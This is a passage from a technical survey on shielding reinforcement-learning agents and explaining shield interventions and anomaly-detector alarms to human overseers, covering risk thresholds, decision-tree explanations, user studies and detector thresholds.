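Their proof can be restated as a traffic example. A car starts at a junction, where traffic sends it left or right with equal probability. On either road the agent can drive carefully, which never leads to a crash, or recklessly, which always does. The probability of a crash over the whole run must not exceed 0.5. An agent that is reckless on only one of the roads crashes half the time, which is within the limit, while an agent that is reckless on both always crashes. When the car is on the left road and the agent proposes to drive recklessly, the shield has no information about what the agent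 would have done on the right. Blocking the action may restrict an agent that is within the limit, but a shield that permits reckless driving on both roads also permits the agent that always crashes.

A shield with a whole-run guarantee therefore has to favour some acceptable agents over others. Heck and colleagues build one from a log of past choices. Their shield starts by permitting only the safest actions, then adds each choice in the log if even the worst agent it would then permit still respects the limit. The result depends on the order of the log. If reckless driving on the left road comes first, the shield permits it there and blocks it on the right road. A true explanation of the block would have to mention the left road.

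Heck and colleagues compared this shield with an absolute shield and with a per-step shield that permits a fixed margin of risk above the safest action. These are two of their results for agents that ignored safety:

| Shield | Power management, limit 1% | Drone delivery, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% violations | 24.0% violations |
| Absolute | 0% violations, 77.1% of actions permitted | 0% violations, 20.7% permitted |
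| Per-step | 47.9% violations, about 100% permitted | 24.0% violations, about 100% permitted |
| Built from a log | 1.0% violations, 79.2% permitted | 20.0% violations, 65.6% permitted |

In both cases the per-step shield made no difference. In other cases it reduced violations, and in some it behaved like the absolute shield, which suggests that the margin is hard to set well. The shield built from a log gave the drone about three times as many options as the absolute shield while staying within the limit.

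Another version builds its log while the agent works. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield in the middle of a run would break the guarantee. The shield blocks an unfamiliar action the first time and may permit it in the next run under identical circumstances, so a description of the road would not explain the difference to an overseer.

A second approach gives each run a risk budget. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a safety level to the state for environments whose probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to unknown probabilities. Before each step, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these budgets may not exceed the agent's remaining budget. At the junction, an agent with a budget of 0.5 could assign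 1 to the left road and 0 to the right, which would let it drive recklessly on the left but not on the right.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield keeps every agent within the limit and that, under mild assumptions, safe agents lose almost no reward. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because their agent commits in advance to how it will use its allowed risk. An agent that only proposes actions doesn't supply that information.

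Budgets also apply to the average risk over the agent's random choices, which makes an intervention harder to describe. With a budget of 0.05 in the braking example, the shield would let the agent keep its speed with a probability of just under 60%, provided it brakes otherwise. An accurate explanation would have to describe this limit on the probability, because the shield doesn't forbid the agent from keeping its speed.

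### When every action is too risky

In the braking example, a threshold of 0.02 blocks both actions. A threshold of 0.05 permits braking, but braking has a 2% chance of leading to the state where even the least risky action has a risk of 0.6, so the shield would block every action there. This can happen even if the model is correct, whereas an absolute shield that starts in a safe state runs out of permitted actions only if something departs from its model.

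Designers have to choose a fallback for states where every action exceeds the risk threshold. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or whichever action has the lowest risk. A fixed action is simple to explain and test, but it may not be the safest one in every state. The lowest-risk action is the safest according to the model, but it may still be very dangerous. If the overseer gets the same message as for an ordinary intervention, it will suggest that the shield has made the situation safe. Telling the overseer that even the best action has a risk of 0.6 would give them a reason to take over.

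When a post-posed shield blocks an action and several permitted ones remain, it has to pick a replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the agent rank its preferred actions, so the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compare two other criteria. One favours states many steps away from any unsafe state, and the other favours states in which the agent could stay safe despite long delays in its information. The two criteria usually led to the same action. The reason for the replacement is separate from the reason for the block, so an overseer who reads "keeping speed was too risky" still doesn't know why the car braked rather than steered.

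### Unknown probabilities, delays and poor sensors

Designers often have to estimate the model's probabilities from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a range for each probability and compute the risk from the worst values in those ranges. Suppose the estimated probability that keeping speed leads to the state with risk 0.6 is between 0.05 and 0.15. The worst-case risk is 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.0985, so even a threshold of 0.075 now blocks the action. More data could narrow the range enough to allow the action, even if nothing on the road changes.

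In their experiments, shields that used single best estimates often missed the required level of safety when data were limited. Shields that used ranges met it, but they were overcautious with few samples, and sometimes the ranges were too wide to build a shield at all. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses ranges to build a shield entirely from existing records, which helps when trying things out would be dangerous. This shield works per step and ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable, so it has the weakness of the repeated shortcut.

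Delays have a similar effect. If a car's information about a pedestrian is half a second old, the shield has to allow for every place the pedestrian could have reached since. In driving simulator tests by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, longer delays made the shield brake earlier. The shield also switched on and off several times during one approach to an intersection, because it guarded against the worst case and the other car then did something harmless. In a grid-world test, a robot had to collect treasures without bumping into a child. As the delay grew from zero to three steps, interventions rose from 90.9 to 122.0 per 2,000 steps and the robot's score fell from 42.5 to 26.8. An overseer would see more interventions with no visible danger, even though the shield worked as designed.

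Sensors may also leave the current state uncertain. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) starts from a shield designed for perfect perception and tracks how likely each state is, given the observations so far. It permits an action only if the action is likely enough to be acceptable under every estimate that fits the data. Suppose keeping speed is acceptable only on a clear road, and estimates of the chance of a clear road range from 80% to 95%. A shield that requires 90% will block the action because it can't rule out an object, not because it has detected one.

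### Large models

The number of states grows quickly with the number of things the shield tracks. For two cars at an intersection, Cano Córdoba and colleagues divided each car's distance into 51 steps and its speed into 21, giving about 1.1 million combinations. A third car would bring the total to about 1.2 billion. Delays also add computation. Their pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds to build without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. With ambiguous sensors, the shield has to track sets of possible states, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of observations that look alike. Scarbro and Mangal's guaranteed method doesn't scale to their largest models, and their faster version, which does, lacks the guarantee.

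One remedy is to compute risks only for states that the agent may soon reach. Könighofer and colleagues do this while the agent is between decisions, for instance while a robot travels down a corridor. The computation isn't guaranteed to finish in time, so the agent needs a harmless option such as waiting. An overseer who sees the robot stop should know whether the shield found a danger or hadn't finished computing the risks.

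In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) build shields for robots that discover obstacles as they move. They compute a small shield for each possible obstacle in advance, then combine the relevant ones as the robot moves. Combining them takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, while recomputing the whole shield took up to five times as long. The combined shield permits only actions that all the small shields permit, and it also removes actions that lead to a dead end, where the small shields have no permitted action in common. It can therefore block an action that every small shield permits, and no single small shield explains that block.

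Designers can also replace part of the calculation with machine learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate the chance that a whole sequence of actions will end safely, without a complete model of the environment. In navigation tests, this made training considerably safer than shielding one step at a time. An overseer can trace the 0.069 in the braking example back to particular next states and their probabilities, but can't do this with a learned estimate.

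### Safety filters for continuous control

Robots and aircraft move continuously, and control engineers often protect them with safety filters that use distances instead of probabilities. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, describe a standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It gives each state a value:

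V(*s*) = the smaller of margin(*s*) and the highest V(*s′*) that any action can reach

The margin is typically the distance to the nearest failure, such as a collision, and is negative once the failure has occurred. V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. When V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. A common filter lets the controller act while V is positive and switches to the safest action when V reaches zero.

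The calculation resembles the risk recursion because both assume the best possible behaviour later on. The main differences are that the standard method predicts a single next state for each action, and that the filter switches to one particular action, whereas a preemptive shield leaves the agent a choice. An overseer can also check a margin in metres against the scene more easily than a probability.

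That advantage disappears when the filter works on camera images. Nakamura and colleagues built a filter that keeps a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag, a failure that is hard to express as a distance. It computes V inside a learned world model, using a classifier that separates safe from failed situations. In a simulated task with cluttered objects, the filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with the unfiltered controller. But V no longer has a physical unit, and Nakamura and colleagues point out that the robot can only be guaranteed to avoid failures "in its representation of the world".

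## Explaining why a shield blocked an action

A finished shield is usually a lookup table that lists the permitted actions for every state. An overseer can confirm that "keep speed" is missing from the list for the current state, but can't tell why from the table. The table can also be very long. A shield that Rieder and colleagues built for a car on a three-lane highway has 232,216 entries.

A decision tree can store the same information more compactly. Each inner node contains a yes-or-no question about the state, called a predicate, such as "is the object less than five metres away?" Each leaf lists the actions permitted in the states that reach it. The answers along the path to the leaf give the reason an action was blocked.

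To build the tree from the table, software looks for the predicate that best separates states with different permitted actions, splits the table in two, and repeats this on each part until all states in a part have the same permitted actions. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026, *dtControl 2+ε*), so the software uses heuristics and may miss a smaller tree.

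Shields tend to need larger trees than ordinary controllers. A controller needs only one action per state, so when several are equally good, the software can pick whichever one lets more states share a leaf. With a shield, states can share a leaf only if they permit exactly the same set of actions, and the highway car's five actions allow 32 different sets. As a single tree, the highway shield has 555 nodes (277 predicates and 278 leaves).

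### Three trees instead of one

Rieder and colleagues split the explanation into three levels, so that an overseer can stop reading after any of them. The Level 1 tree sorts states into four categories, using the risk of each action and the shield's risk threshold:

- **Safe:** every action is within the threshold.
- **Critical:** some actions are within it and others exceed it.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds it, but the agent hasn't broken the rule yet.
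- **Unsafe:** the agent has already broken the rule.

The state in the earlier braking example is labeled safe with a threshold of 0.075, critical with 0.05 and dangerous with 0.02. An overseer who sees "safe" may not expect keeping speed to carry a 6.9% risk of a crash, so the threshold should appear next to the label.

A Level 2 tree gives the permitted actions if the state is critical, or the action with the lowest risk if it is dangerous. Each Level 2 tree covers only the states in one leaf of the Level 1 tree. For the car four metres from an obstacle, Level 1 classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and Level 2 gives the five-metre limit on keeping speed.

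These two trees describe a pattern in the shield's decisions. Level 3, the execution tree, shows what could happen if the agent took the blocked action. Software builds it in four steps:

1. It assumes that the agent takes the blocked action now and the safest available action at every later step.
2. It finds the most probable trace that ends in a violation, then the next most probable, and so on.
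3. It stops when the combined probability of these traces passes the risk threshold.
4. It merges traces that begin in the same way, which turns the list into a tree.

The second step uses an algorithm that finds the shortest routes through a network. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum of distances, so the most probable trace becomes the shortest route.

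### A blocked move on a frozen lake

Rieder and colleagues test the method on Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery tiles and holes that an agent must cross to reach a goal. Each move succeeds with a probability of 0.95; otherwise, the agent slips in another direction. The shield has a risk threshold of 0.075 and no limit on the number of steps.

At position (6,7), the shield blocks a move north. The execution tree consists of traces that begin with this move and end in a hole, and their combined probability of 0.08 is above the threshold. Some of these traces must involve a fall on a later move, because a hole directly to the north would give a trace with a probability of 0.95, and a slip on the first move can contribute at most 0.05. An overseer who looked only at the neighbouring tiles could easily miss this risk.

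However, the risk of moving north is at least 0.08 and could be much higher, because the software stops collecting traces once they pass the threshold. An overseer who compares 0.08 with 0.075 might think the decision was close and override the shield. The shield's designers could prevent this by printing the full risk beside the tree, since the shield has to compute it anyway.

The execution tree can also make an action look worse than it is, because it contains only traces that end badly. Every trace in the tree for moving north ends in a fall, although the agent might have up to a 92% chance of never falling in. With a threshold of zero, even a single, very improbable trace can justify a block.

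The Level 2 tree for the lake's dangerous states is easier to remember. The agent should move east if the nearest hole to the east is far enough away, and otherwise move towards the nearest safe state.

### How large the trees are

Rieder and colleagues built shields for four versions of the highway and for an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The highway shields keep the car at least 20 metres from other vehicles, and all six shields have a threshold of zero. The tree sizes below are numbers of nodes:

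| Environment | Table entries | Single tree | Level 1 | Level 2 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, normal ground | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

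(For three lanes with variable speed, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes: just under 70 nodes at Level 1 and an average of 36 at Level 2.)

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with any tree. Splitting the tree into levels helps a lot when the car can change its speed, but much less in the other cases. In the simplest case, Level 1 is as large as the single tree, so the overseer would be better off with the single tree, which also gives the permitted actions.

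Some trees are also much larger than average. On the two-lane highway with variable speed, one Level 2 tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. When the car is in a state that the large tree covers, the overseer gets an explanation nearly as large as the single tree, which has 113 nodes.

On random frozen lakes of up to 50 by 50 tiles, tree size depended on how close together the holes were. When holes covered about 4% of the lake, the trees stayed small even on very large grids. At 20% they grew, because a tile surrounded by several holes may be dangerous instead of critical, and telling the two apart takes more predicates and therefore a longer explanation.

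An overseer who has to react also needs the explanation quickly. In the highway tests, learning a Level 2 tree took about 1.3 to 3.6 seconds on average, which is too long for a driver. Rieder and colleagues compute these trees at runtime, but each one depends only on a leaf of the Level 1 tree, so designers could prepare them all in advance. Preparing execution trees in advance is harder, because every blocked action in every state has its own tree.

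### Predicates supplied by a person

The small trees depend heavily on predicates that Rieder and colleagues wrote by hand. Without these predicates, the software can only compare a state variable with a constant, as in "x ≤ 6". A tree of such comparisons can still describe the shield exactly, but it may amount to a list of coordinates. "The agent is in column 6" doesn't explain why a move is dangerous. For Frozen Lake, Rieder and colleagues therefore added the distance to the nearest hole, both overall and in each compass direction.

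The highway predicates include more of the reasoning. One of them computes how much distance the car would have to spare if it accelerated:

spare distance = gap − (own speed + increase − other car's speed) − 20

Suppose the gap is 30 metres, the car is 5 metres per step faster than the vehicle ahead, and accelerating would add another 2. The spare distance is then 30 − 7 − 20 = 3 metres, so accelerating doesn't immediately break the 20-metre rule. The predicate includes a prediction of the next step, which is part of what the shield does, so the tree only has to check whether the spare distance is large enough.

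A person can therefore shrink a tree by moving complexity from its nodes into its predicates. In the extreme case, a predicate meaning "the shield permits braking here" would produce a tiny tree that explained nothing. Kinská and colleagues acknowledge that how well people understand a tree depends on its size and also on its predicates, whose complexity a node count doesn't measure.

A predicate's name can also mislead. One Level 2 tree for the two-lane highway forbids changing lanes when the car is "next to" a car in the other lane. The paper's appendix defines this to mean that the car will be within the other vehicle's 20-metre safety zone at the next step. The other vehicle could still be more than 20 metres ahead, and an overseer looking out of the side window would not see it.

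Writing good predicates takes knowledge of both the environment and the shield. The Level 1 tree for three lanes with variable speed is large because of special cases in which the car can move into the right lane and then either brake in time or switch back. Rieder and colleagues report that a predicate for these cases would make the tree much smaller but require more detailed knowledge. They want to automate the writing of predicates. Kinská and colleagues have taken a step toward this for controllers with a tool that extracts predicates from the conditions in the model's source text. It works best if the person who wrote the model used conditions that other people find meaningful.

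Poor predicates make the Level 1 and Level 2 trees larger, but not less accurate. Rieder and colleagues keep splitting until every state has exactly the label the shield computed for it, so the trees also reproduce the shield's mistakes. With three lanes and variable speed, shielded agents still had a few crashes during training because the world model didn't match the simulator perfectly. At some point before each crash, the shield must have treated a risky action as risk-free, and the explanation would have listed that action as permitted.

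### Whether smaller trees are easier to understand

The number of nodes is only a proxy for how well people understand a tree. Such proxies are common in the field. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) attributes this to the time, varied participants and ethical review that user studies require. It proposes its own proxy, based on how much time and memory a computer needs to run the agent's policy.

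*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) measured how quickly and accurately 69 people answered 98 questions about decision trees. The depth of the deepest leaf they had to consult to answer a question had the strongest influence, and the size of the whole tree mattered less. The trees in these tasks had at most 11 leaves, so the result may not carry over exactly to a tree with 278.

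If depth is what matters, the three levels may help less than you would expect from the node counts. An overseer usually asks about one state and so follows one path. Suppose all the trees for the largest highway shield are balanced, with every leaf at about the same depth. A path through the single 555-node tree would then contain eight or nine predicates. A path through a 57-node Level 1 tree would contain four or five, and a path through a 45-node Level 2 tree would add another four or five. The overseer would therefore read about the same number of predicates either way to learn which actions are permitted. Real trees are rarely balanced, so the actual paths could be longer or shorter. The levels more clearly help an overseer who only wants to know how serious the situation is, because that overseer can stop after Level 1.

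*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews other evidence on size and finds it limited and conflicting. In one study, larger models didn't reduce people's understanding and may have increased it by showing more steps. In another, medical experts rejected learned rules because they were too short. An experienced driver might likewise distrust a shield whose only reason for braking is "less than five metres", since the safe distance depends on speed.

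Even a small tree can be too much for people without technical training. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, some participants didn't want to see the tree, though it had only two layers, and one compared it to a running program. Another asked for a mark showing their position in the tree, so they could follow the branch that applied to them. A shield's designers could easily highlight the path for the current state, or show only that path.

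### Simplifying the shield itself

Designers can also get a smaller tree by changing what it describes. Kinská and colleagues do this for controllers, using a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Each move has a 10% chance of sending the robot south instead. An earlier version of the tool produces an exact tree with 33 nodes. Leaving out states where the choice of action makes no difference reduces it to 21 nodes with no loss of performance. If the designers accept a drop of up to 0.001 in the probability of success, they need only five nodes, and the robot goes up to the edge, then right to the edge, then down.

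This tree accurately describes what the robot does, because it replaces the original controller. A simplified tree that only explained the original shield would be wrong about some states, and the overseer would not know which. Some of the simplifications also don't work for a shield. Kinská and colleagues ignore states that their controller never reaches, but a shield has to work with any agent, including one that heads straight for unsafe states.

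The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) suggests replacing the shield with a simpler one that may intervene more often than necessary. For example, an exact shield might block "keep speed" at distances between five and eight metres, depending on the speed of both cars and the state of the road. A simpler shield could always block it below eight metres, a rule that an overseer could remember and check at a glance.

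The simpler shield would no longer meet Alshiekh and colleagues' requirement of minimal interference, and the overseer would see more unnecessary interventions. It can still be safe if it blocks everything the exact shield blocks, but it must always leave the agent at least one action. A shield with a risk threshold must also allow the safest action in every state, because its risk calculation assumes that the agent can take it. The tradeoff would be worthwhile if overseers handled a few more false alarms with clear reasons better than fewer alarms with complicated ones. Cano Córdoba leaves the idea to future work, so nobody has measured this tradeoff yet.

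### Explaining the agent and its risks together

*xSRL*, a method by Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), covers both the agent's task and its safety, unlike a shield's trees. It learns from recordings of the agent at work, so it needs no world model. It groups similar states into clusters and labels each cluster in English, using predicates that a person supplies. It then draws a graph with the clusters as nodes and the agent's actions as arrows, each with a probability. This part comes from an earlier method called CAPS.

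Shefin and colleagues add learned estimates of the agent's future reward and future safety violations to every cluster. If the agent has a separate safety policy that can replace its actions, the graph marks each arrow as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", so an overseer can see where the agent was pursuing its goal and where the safety policy was controlling its actions.

A shield estimates risk by assuming the safest possible behaviour after the current action, whereas *xSRL* assumes that the agent carries on as usual. A reckless driver on an empty road might have a low risk by the first calculation and a high one by the second. An overseer deciding whether to take over could use both estimates to judge whether the agent can still avoid an accident and whether it probably will.

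But the graph gives the average risk for each cluster, which can hide the riskiest states. If nine states in a cluster of ten have a risk of 0.02 and the tenth has a risk of 0.9, the average is about 0.11.

The graphs were also often inaccurate. Shefin and colleagues compared them with about 2,000 steps of each agent's behaviour in a navigation task, where the agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For an undisturbed agent, the graph correctly predicted the agent's action 63.4% of the time. This fell to 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the agent's actions, and was between 31.7% and 34.25% for three agents with safety mechanisms. The error in the graphs' risk estimates ranged from 33.2% to 62.8%. By comparison, Rieder and colleagues' trees match their shield in every state, but only because their world model has a manageable number of states.

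### What the xSRL study measured

Shefin and colleagues tested their explanations on 270 people. One group of 90 saw only the reward and risk estimates for particular states, another saw only the CAPS graph, and a third saw the combined *xSRL* graph. All of them watched videos of the agent succeeding normally, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with a safety mechanism. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. These were their average scores:

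| Explanation | Agents without a safety mechanism | Agents with one |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.14% | 68.88% |
| CAPS graph | 60.37% | 73.7% |
| *xSRL* graph | 60.37% | 77.4% |

The results support the graph much more clearly than the risk estimates, although Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation works best. Adding the risk estimates to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agents, the ones an overseer would most need to understand. For the protected agents it added 3.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size.

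Participants also had to choose the safer of two agents, only one of which had a safety mechanism. Averaged over the three mechanisms, about 81% chose correctly with the *xSRL* graph, 84% with the CAPS graph and 70% with only the estimates. With one mechanism, only 40% of those who saw just the estimates chose correctly, which is worse than guessing. The videos had already shown unprotected agents failing and protected ones succeeding, so the better scores may partly reflect what participants remembered from the videos.

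The study measured how well people understood an agent after watching it, at their own pace. Participants didn't have to notice a failure as it happened or decide whether to override an intervention, so the results can't show whether such explanations help an overseer catch failures.

### Putting the reasons into words

Cano Córdoba also suggests adding a language model to the shield that would explain each decision in terms of what the environment might do next. Rieder and colleagues plan to investigate whether generative AI can make their explanations understandable to non-specialists, but neither has built such a layer yet.

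A language model could use the trees to explain why the shield blocked an action. For the blocked move on the frozen lake, its input could include the position, the risk threshold and the traces that end in a hole. It could then answer follow-up questions, such as why the agent may not go north when the tile to the north is solid ice. But it might also write that the agent "would probably fall in", when the traces only establish a risk of at least 8%. Readers would not notice this error in fluent text unless they also saw the number in the tree. For routine messages, a fixed template could avoid the problem: "North blocked: risk of falling in at least 8%, limit 7.5%."

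People may also prefer text even when it helps them less. In an experiment from *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's actions using a decision tree, a text or a program. Those with the tree got about one more question right on average than those with a text, but participants rated one of the two text versions as significantly more useful than the tree. So a designer who asks overseers whether they prefer a tree or a written explanation could end up choosing the one that helps them less in predicting the agent's actions.

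## Explaining an alarm from an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector's alarm isn't based on a broken rule, so it can show what is unusual about a situation but not, by itself, why that would be dangerous.

### How a reading becomes an alarm

Feng (2023), in *PARs*, gives the example of a water tank with an inlet pump and an outlet valve. (Feng's tank also has a temperature sensor, which the fault doesn't involve.) Suppose that the normal records are of three kinds, and that a new reading arrives:

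| | Water level | Pump | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal record A | 11.0 | on | open |
| Normal record B | 11.3 | off | closed |
| Normal record C | 6.0 | on | closed |
| New reading | 11.1 | on | closed |

Each value in the new reading is normal, and so is each pair of values. For example, the pump often runs while the level is high, but then the valve is open. Only the combination of all three is new. The pump is filling a tank whose level is already high, and the water can't drain because the valve is closed.

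One way to score such a reading is by its distance from the closest normal record. If a switch in a different position adds 1 to the distance, and each unit of difference in water level also adds 1, the new reading is 1.1 from record A, 1.2 from B and 5.1 from C, so its score is 1.1.

Another score is reconstruction error. Engineers train a neural network to compress normal readings and rebuild them. The network should rebuild unusual readings less accurately, and the score is the size of the difference between the original reading and the rebuilt one. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) points out that such networks often rebuild abnormal inputs well too, which hides the anomaly.

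Detectors can also use disagreement among models. Römer and colleagues give each observation to two networks, one with fixed random settings and one that has learned to imitate the first on successful runs. The two give similar outputs unless the observation is unfamiliar.

The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For robots that follow written instructions, *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold from successful runs, as Römer and colleagues do. It uses the highest score from each of *n* successful runs, and the target is false alarms in 5% of such runs. The threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 63 runs, that is the 61st score. With fewer than 19 runs, the position is past the highest recorded score, so there are too few runs to support a 5% limit.

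The choice of threshold greatly affects both how many failures a detector catches and how many false alarms it raises. Römer and colleagues' detector combines the networks' disagreement with a score for how uncertain the robot's next actions are, and raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds. With one type of threshold, it caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. With a stricter type, it caught 59% and flagged 13%. When either score was enough to raise an alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. The mathematical limit on false alarms applies only to the stricter type of threshold.

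### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but dangerous

One of Rolland and colleagues' recordings shows a person walking through the background while a robot works. Their detector correctly marks that corner of the image as anomalous because the person is new, but the person doesn't affect the robot's task.

An anomaly detector can also miss a failure when the signal it tracks looks normal. Darwish and colleagues' monitor tracks which objects in the camera image most influence the robot's next action. In most of the failures it didn't detect, the right object was influencing the robot, as in a successful run, but the robot physically missed it.

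The way researchers test detectors can hide this second mismatch. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) object that the usual tests reward a detector for accepting familiar images even when the classifier gets them wrong. They compared a simple detector, which uses the classifier's own confidence, with a more elaborate one called GradNorm. On a standard error measure, the simple detector did 27.54% worse than GradNorm in the usual test, but 16.55% better when the familiar images included only those the classifier got right.

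### Four explanations of one reading

The main forms of explanation would give an overseer quite different information about the tank:

| Form | Explanation of the new reading |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Valve 0.4, level 0.3, pump 0.2 |
| Short rule | If the level is above 10 and the pump is on, the valve should be open. |
| Nearest normal examples | Records A and B, next to the new reading |
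| Description by a vision-language model | "The outlet valve is closed while the pump is filling a nearly full tank. The tank may overflow." |

**Feature attribution** gives each sensor a weight for how much it contributed to the anomaly. In Feng's illustration, for example, temperature gets a weight of 0.1. Common methods such as LIME and SHAP calculate the weights by repeatedly changing the reading slightly and recording how the detector responds. This takes time, which is a drawback when an overseer is waiting.

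The weights can make three sensors each look somewhat abnormal, although each value is ordinary by itself. They also don't show what the valve should be doing, and the sensor with the most weight may be the wrong one. Feng altered one to three features in normal records, so that the right answer was known, and measured what share of the altered features each method ranked at the top. On average, LIME found 39%, SHAP 59%, and Feng's own rule-based method 66%.

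For images, the equivalent of these weights is a heatmap, which colours the unusual regions. It shows the overseer where to look, but the overseer still has to work out what is wrong there.

**A short rule** states what normally holds and which part of the reading breaks it. Feng's software learns such rules from the training data in advance, so finding the best five for an alarm takes 0.22 seconds on average. Finding an anchor, an older kind of rule, takes 25.71 seconds, and the result is less informative. For the tank, the anchor would be "if the level is above 10, the pump is on and the valve is closed, this is an anomaly", which only repeats the reading and the verdict.

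However, the new reading breaks three rules, and each one blames a different part:

- If the level is above 10 and the pump is on, the valve should be open.
- If the level is above 10 and the valve is closed, the pump should be off.
- If the pump is on and the valve is closed, the level should be at most 10.

Feng's software ranks rules by how reliably they hold and how many records they cover. Suppose the log contains 500 records like A, 300 like B and 200 like C. All three rules hold without exception, so the one that covers the most records comes first, and it points to the valve. If B had been the most common, the first rule would have pointed to the pump. The order depends on how the tank usually operates, which doesn't indicate whether the valve has jammed or someone forgot to turn off the pump. An overseer who sees all three rules is less likely to settle on the wrong part.

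The rules also describe the data and not the detector, as Feng acknowledges. The software will supply a rule if the reading breaks one, even if the detector raised the alarm for another reason. A rule can qualify even if nearly 10% of the normal records that meet its conditions break it. Feng found that the software was less likely to find a rule for a false alarm than for a true one, so a missing rule is weak evidence of a false alarm. This evidence is even weaker for a machine with three sensors, because the software finds fewer rules when it has few features to relate to one another.

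A comparison with the nearest normal examples leaves the interpretation to the overseer. Record A suggests that the valve should be open, and record B suggests that the pump should be off. If the display has room for only one record, it will show A, because A's water level is 0.1 closer to the new reading, a difference unrelated to the fault.

The detector can construct a normal example instead of retrieving one. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) does this by changing an abnormal reading until it should count as normal. The paper reports that some of the resulting explanations were not valid. On one dataset, letting the software change every signal increased the number of valid explanations but gave the user many more changes to read.

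The main drawback of comparisons is the time they take the overseer, especially when the examples are long. *DEEPLENS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that puts unfamiliar texts next to normal ones, groups similar texts and highlights important words. With the full tool, 24 programmers found an average of 3.54 types of unfamiliar text, compared with 1.25 without the grouping and highlighting. They were searching stored data, so the result doesn't show how well an overseer would do during a live alarm.

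**A vision-language model**, which takes images and text as input and writes text, can judge whether an anomaly is dangerous, which the detector's alarm alone does not show. Rolland and colleagues give one a description of the task, the current image, the most similar image from a successful demonstration, and a heatmap. The model describes the anomaly and classifies it as harmless or a failure. In their tests, this removed many false alarms but added a few missed failures.

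The warning that the tank may overflow would come from the model's general knowledge, since the score contains no information about overflowing. The model may therefore give a plausible reason that played no part in the alarm. It also needs a lot of memory to run. Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) report in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* that one detector of this kind needs over 30 gigabytes, while their own needs 17.6 megabytes.

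The anomaly detector CONVAD estimates whether an image shows certain named features, such as a hole or a dark interior, and computes a score from those estimates. Its explanation lists the features that contributed most to the score. A second part of the detector, which doesn't use named features, decides roughly one case in ten, and in those cases the list doesn't give the real reason for the decision.

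Stropeni and colleagues asked 32 people to judge whether a detector's verdict on a product image was correct and whether its explanation was helpful. They counted an explanation as misleading if a participant found it at least partly helpful but misjudged whether the verdict was correct. This happened in 3.1% of responses for CONVAD, and in 11.7% and 18.4% for two detectors that use language models. These rates depend on the accuracy of the detectors as well as the quality of the explanations, because a detector that makes fewer mistakes gives people fewer wrong verdicts to believe. No group judged the verdicts without explanations, so the study can't show whether any of the explanations improved people's judgment.

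A larger test suggests caution about descriptions of robots in particular. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge from recordings whether 2,197 robot attempts had succeeded. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures and the share of successes a model recognizes. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether two parts are touching. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, and for an overseer who relies on them, a missed failure is more dangerous than a false alarm. Longer reasoning didn't help, and it tended to accompany wrong answers.

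### Which form users prefer

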